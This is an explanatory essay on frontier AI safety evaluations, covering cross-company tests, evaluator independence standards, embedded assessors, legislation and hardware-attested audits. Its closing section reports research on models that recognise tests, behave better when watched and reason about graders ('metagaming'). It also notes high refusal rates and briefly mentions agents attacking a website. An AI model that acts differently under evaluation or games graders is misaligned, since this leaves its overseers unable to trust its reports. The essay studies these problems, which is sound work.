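In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards so that the other could test the models themselves. The tests measured behaviour, such as inventing facts or going along with harmful requests, and did not assess whether the models had reached either company's capability thresholds.

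OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests for invented facts. Its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often but also made more mistakes. Which behaviour is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose that, on 100 questions, one model gives 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones, another gives 40 right and 50 wrong, and both decline the rest. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one has no penalty, the second model scores higher, by 40 to 20. If each wrong answer loses a point, the first scores higher, by 10 to −10. The models tie when the penalty is half a point, and the two companies would have to agree on whether the right penalty for their users is above or below that.

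Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in most of its simulations, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. But Anthropic warned against treating the results as exact comparisons, since each company knew its own models much better than the other's. OpenAI also found that its automatic grader had misjudged some of the jailbreak results. The exercise was more useful for finding problems that a company had missed in its own model than for ranking the models, because each company used its own tests and the two never agreed on a procedure.

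### Why the companies keep separate definitions

Developers have good reasons for some of the differences. OpenAI bases its levels on its own analysis of how harm could happen, and it defines High for AI research by comparison with its own researchers in 2024. A company with different staff and more computers might need another baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* states that the company wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and it sets out separate recommendations for the whole industry.

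Judgement also lets a company discount the result of a bad test. A rule that made any model Critical at 100% on ExploitBench would have classified Astra on a score that might have come from memory. OpenAI found better evidence by building a test from newer flaws. The Victorian actuaries' objection to uniform rules applies here too.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic can change its policy at any time, so "the central principle is trust". If one company defines a threshold, chooses the tests and decides whether a model has crossed it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company revised the threshold because the science improved or because a model was close to crossing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to its thresholds for AI research and novel weapons. These changes may well have made the thresholds clearer, but Anthropic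 could make the changes more credible by also publishing how its recent models would have fared under the old wording.

A competitor's release can also change what a developer does after it rates a model as dangerous. Under the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, it would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, The Indian Express reports. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. To use this exception, OpenAI has to apply its own levels to a rival's model, which it knows less about than the rival does. Common definitions of the levels would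 make that rating easier to check.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has tried to bring the frameworks closer together. In 2025 it published technical reports on how its members assess capabilities and set thresholds, and the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. This gives the companies a common vocabulary and helps them learn from one another's methods. But the Forum depends on its members and can't require any of them to accept another's threshold. According to Mowshowitz's summary in a companion post, Anthropic reviewed its policy and concluded that it had prompted rivals to write frameworks but had not produced agreement on how risky particular models are.

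OpenAI has since argued for standards from outside the industry. Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that its framework and Anthropic's might need to become widely mandated standards involving outside auditors, governments or international bodies. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company's call for "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks for harmonised rules on transparency. The most concrete project is a smaller one, a common rating system for jailbreaks that OpenAI says it is working on with industry partners. This would make it easier to compare safeguards, though each company would still decide which of its models need them.

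## Outside evaluations before release

Outside evaluators already test some models before release, though usually on the developer's timetable. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its launch in September 2026. According to SecureBio's disclosure, which NPR describes, it reduced the scope of its assessment and still got only four business days, or six calendar days. Under AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

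A shorter test can rule out less. Suppose a team can make and check 15 attempts a day to get dangerous help from a model, and every attempt fails. After n independent failures, the highest success rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

An evaluation team with twenty days can run 300 attempts and, if none succeeds, rule out a success rate above 1%. If the team has only four days, it can run 60 attempts, and seeing no successes rules out only rates above about 5%. It also has less time to improve its harness or investigate an odd result.

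Short notice seems to be normal. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, blamed the companies' bargaining power, which lets them almost dictate terms. Developers do have one fair reason to leave testing late. Evaluators who received a model two months before launch would have plenty of time but might be testing something quite different from what the public gets.

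### The conditions in AEF-1

AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations. SecureBio helped write it and has published an account of how it applies each part.

SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the developer will release, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, because an attacker may find a way around both. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for a launch candidate and a variant called "railfree". Suppose a launch candidate refuses 95 of 100 dangerous requests, while the unguarded version answers 60 of them correctly. A tester who saw only the launch candidate could conclude that the model lacks the knowledge to answer, when it is mostly the safeguards that prevent it from answering.

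If the developer gives too little time or access, the evaluator can still go ahead, but it must tell readers how much time and access it got and how the shortage probably affected its judgement of the risk. AEF-1 therefore didn't get SecureBio its 20 days, but it gave SecureBio a benchmark for the complaint and readers a reason to treat the result with caution.

Evaluators also need to be free to do their own analysis. SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the interpretation and writing of its public reports. The developer sees a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but it has no authority to remove unflattering results. If SecureBio withholds anything, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. Readers of a heavily redacted report, such as METR's November assessment of Anthropic, have to trust the evaluator's account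 of what the missing evidence would have shown.

The disclosure rules cover much of what caused problems in the coding tests. SecureBio reports which tests it ran, which harness, tools and settings it used, which version of the model it had, and how long it had access. It leaves out trade secrets and details that could help someone cause harm. It also takes some precautions that go beyond AEF-1, such as comparing the model's performance on a held-out set with that on the other tasks. Developers get only summary figures, so they can't train for particular tasks.

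AEF-1 lets evaluators choose their own tasks and scoring, so two of them could follow it, test the same model for biological risk and publish figures that nobody can compare. This is partly unavoidable, since the Forum's members study subjects as different as biology, hacking and mental health. It also follows from the rule on freedom of analysis, which lets evaluators replace a saturated test, as the EU's code does, or investigate an unexpected danger.

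AEF-1 is therefore closer to a profession's code of conduct than to the scoring rule in DARPA's speech tests. It protects the evaluator's judgement from the developer, whereas a fixed metric, the approach NIST's current testing programme takes, would replace much of that judgement. In biology, a working group has begun looking for an approach between the two. The first item in its programme, which NTI (2026) published in August, is to make evaluation results comparable. The programme defines a result as the performance of a specified system under a specified procedure, so the prompts, tools, safeguards and evaluator's access are all part of the result.

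### What evaluators owe to the companies

AEF-1 also covers evaluators' conflicts of interest. METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but NPR reports that METR says its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts some staff from AI labs, and some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills a project needs against possible bias.

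SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of a test, but it never accepts funding that depends on the result. This removes the most obvious incentive to bias the result, but subtler ones remain. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, list several, including reliance on repeat contracts from one company, shares that a former employee can't yet sell, and the hope of a job with the company. They cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

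A recent criticism of AEF-1 concerns these subtler ties. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. A person who left the company last month, or who has an offer from it, can truthfully answer no. His example is METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which METR recorded "No" for simultaneous employment while one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. His source is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR evidently told readers about the talks although that question didn't require it to. AEF-1 also has a general clause on disclosing relevant conflicts, which ought to cover a job offer, but an evaluator with something to hide could exploit the gap in the specific questions.

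Bak-Coleman's proposed remedy is ordinary practice elsewhere. The scientific journal PNAS, for example, treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before submission. Evaluators usually reply to such criticism that their field is small. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes outside verification of AI, puts it at a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths with those they assess. That is a good reason not to ban everyone with a past connection, but they can still be asked to disclose it.

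AEF-1 bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly bar a rival from doing so. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, in which Anthropic had invested in 2025, as one of its embedded assessors. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. The public announcements don't suggest that Anthropic controls Goodfire, as Bak-Coleman acknowledges, but the case shows why rivals matter, since an investor in a competitor might gain from a harsh finding rather than the mild one that would benefit an investor in the developer.

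### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded assessors work inside a company with access much like an employee's, so they can examine logs, safeguards and internal practices that an evaluator with a few days' access to a model never sees. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in mid-September 2026 with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture already had a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote companies' use of its AI tools. NPR found that the two firms' press releases did not mention this potential conflict of interest.

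A few days later, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out what more than 100 signatories considered necessary for such work to be credible. An embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company, which would appear to exclude Accenture unless its existing work is minor. The signatories also want several evaluators in each company, the same access as highly privileged employees, publication with only limited and temporary redactions, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. In Accenture's favour, a large firm can survive losing one client more easily than a small nonprofit can, although Arthur Andersen's size did not help Enron's investors.

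Access also depends on employees feeling free to talk to evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was committed to embedding external assessors. These statements don't establish who is right. In its letter, the Forum asks for candid one-on-one conversations with staff and for protection against retaliation, but the protection it describes covers evaluators, not the employees who talk to them.

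Curi (2026) reports in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that political critics have also singled out evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. Some White House officials and AI executives also consider the established evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that it takes no funding from the laboratories and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended.

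These complaints are about opposite biases, since someone with ties to a movement that worries about AI might exaggerate a danger, while someone with ties to OpenAI might play it down. Readers can't calculate how far the two biases offset each other, so a suspicious reader has to check the work itself. It is much easier to check a coding score with published logs than an investigator's account of why a group of agents attacked a website.

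The alternatives also involve conflicts of interest. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories could review each other's models. The reviewers would be expert and suspicious, but each side would also have a reason to find fault. A White House official told Axios that the companies know the most about AI and should agree among themselves on what they want. The companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), accepts that outside assessments can confirm safety claims and add independence, but recommends them only "where appropriate". If the developer decides when an assessment is appropriate, the evaluators' bargaining position doesn't improve.

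### From promises to legal duties

A legal duty could change that. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Governments have moved in this direction, but none of the main US or EU measures prescribes a common test score (see table). The table's entries for the two California bills are based on the 2025 versions.

| Measure | Outside check | Common metric |
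|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Companies promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator | None in the pledge |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluation of models in some circumstances | Training compute for coverage; no required benchmark |
| California SB 813 | Private bodies approved by the state certify models | None; each body proposes its own plan |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors must enrol with a state agency | None |
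| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly outside audit of large developers from 2028 | Compute and revenue for coverage; no common test score |

The accord is the weakest of these because it is voluntary. CNBC notes that it also leaves open who will fund the evaluators, how much access they will get and whom they will report to. One company could keep the promise by giving a small nonprofit four days with a finished model, while another could give several teams a year inside the company.

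SB 813 would create a market in verification. Under the 2025 version, the attorney general could approve private organisations that each presented a plan for keeping risks acceptable, and certification would help a developer defend itself against some lawsuits. Supporters can argue that specialist bodies would update their tests faster than a legislature could. But if several bodies' certificates had equal legal value, developers would have reason to choose the most lenient body, and without a common metric the attorney general would struggle to notice this. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns more generally that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

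The 2025 version of AB 1405 would set up a public system for enrolling AI auditors with the state and reporting their misconduct. Like AEF-1, it regulates the testers but not the content of their tests, so an enrolled auditor could still use any benchmark.

Illinois goes furthest, requiring yearly audits from 2028. NPR reported in the autumn of 2026 that no law required outside evaluations, which was true of the duties then in force but overlooked the Illinois audits. These audits may not make companies easier to compare, because each large developer writes its own safety framework. An auditor who checks whether a company kept to its framework would judge OpenAI by "High" and "Critical" and Anthropic by CB-1 and CB-2, so both companies could pass while allowing different amounts of risk. Such an audit would still catch a company that ignored its own rules.

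NPR describes outside evaluation under the EU AI Act as a recommendation, while Koivula and Tlaie write that the code of practice requires it in certain situations. Both can be right because companies choose whether to sign the code. The EU must also decide who counts as independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop that its AI Office held on the subject.

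Legislators could probably agree on testing conditions sooner than on a score. A minimum testing period of 20 business days is easy to write into law and check, and it wouldn't become obsolete when a benchmark saturated. It would have helped SecureBio. Separately, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that an independent body handle accreditation and funding, because companies currently produce the evaluations themselves or select the firms that do.

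### A test run signed by secure hardware

Some of the distrust between developers and evaluators is about files. A developer doesn't want to hand over its model's weights, and an evaluator doesn't want to hand over its secret questions. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose to solve this with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't look inside. A test would run as follows:

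1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test's code and data.
2. The sealed environment starts from published software. The secure chip signs a statement of exactly which software is running, and both parties check the signature.
3. The developer encrypts the model and the auditor encrypts the test so that only the sealed environment can open them. Neither sees the other's files.
4. The environment runs the test and produces a single overall result.
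5. It computes a hash of the model and of the test. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file. The chip signs a statement that ties these hashes to the result, and the statement goes into a public log.
6. When customers later use the model in another sealed environment, that environment checks the model's hash against the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the tested model and its result.

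The signature proves that this model produced this result on this test, and step 6 proves that the customer is using the same model. A developer could not submit a well-behaved model for testing and sell a different one, as critics suspected Meta of doing on Chatbot Arena. The protocol also prevents honest mistakes, such as mixing up two sets of results or releasing the wrong version.

In a small first test of the idea, Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It answered 51.4% of the MMLU questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip. The sealed version had to run on a general-purpose processor and produced 1.84 tokens a second, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about nine minutes, compared with five seconds on the graphics chip. The summary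 of *Attestable Audits* gives the cost as 21.7 times that of the graphics chip, but this leaves out the cost of the sealed environment. The paper later gives prices of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for the sealed version and $0.12 for the graphics chip, a ratio of about 48. Most of the extra cost came from using a general-purpose processor, and Schnabl and colleagues expect newer graphics chips with built-in protection to bring the ratio down to about five.

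The parties still have to trust whoever makes the hardware, which in this experiment was Amazon. They could repeat the run on several manufacturers' equipment and rely on whichever one they trusted, but then a flaw in any of the systems could leak the model or the questions. Very large models are also a problem, because the protected chips available at the time could not work together on one model.

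A signature doesn't make a test good, either. In the invented programming test, the developer's 80% and the evaluator's 60% could both carry valid signatures. The hashes would show that the two had run different tests, which the percentages alone don't, but the developer and evaluator would still have to argue about which test mattered.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-designed test with a valid signature can mislead if the model recognises the test and behaves differently as a result. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Shown one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached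 92%. Newer models may well do better, as those in the study are now more than a year old.

There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research found that models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning treated the situation as a test. The researchers varied that reasoning themselves, so the result is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation would be. But their scenarios were artificial, and the effect could be larger or smaller in ordinary use.

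A model's ability to recognise tests can distort its score. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it recognises as tests and in 5% of all others, and that it recognises 80% of the test cases. The measured rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5%, or 1.8%, although the model would misbehave in 5% of real uses that it did not mistake for tests. If the next version recognises 95% of the test cases and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 1.2%. The developer could honestly report that misbehaviour in its tests had fallen by a third, even though the model had only become better at recognising them.

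Repeating the test doesn't correct this error. A second evaluator using the same tasks and settings would get the same 1.2%, and the agreement would make the figure look more reliable. Using several independently designed tests helps more, because a model is less likely to recognise them than one familiar benchmark. This is a reason to let evaluators keep their own private tests instead of following the common procedure that would make their scores comparable.

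Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and advised readers to consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness. It also revised a section on "verbalized metagaming", its name for a model reasoning in writing about how a grader will judge or reward it. Counting such passages gives readers some idea of how far to trust a low failure rate. But the count includes only what the model writes down, so a model that recognised a test without mentioning it would lower both the count and the failure rate.
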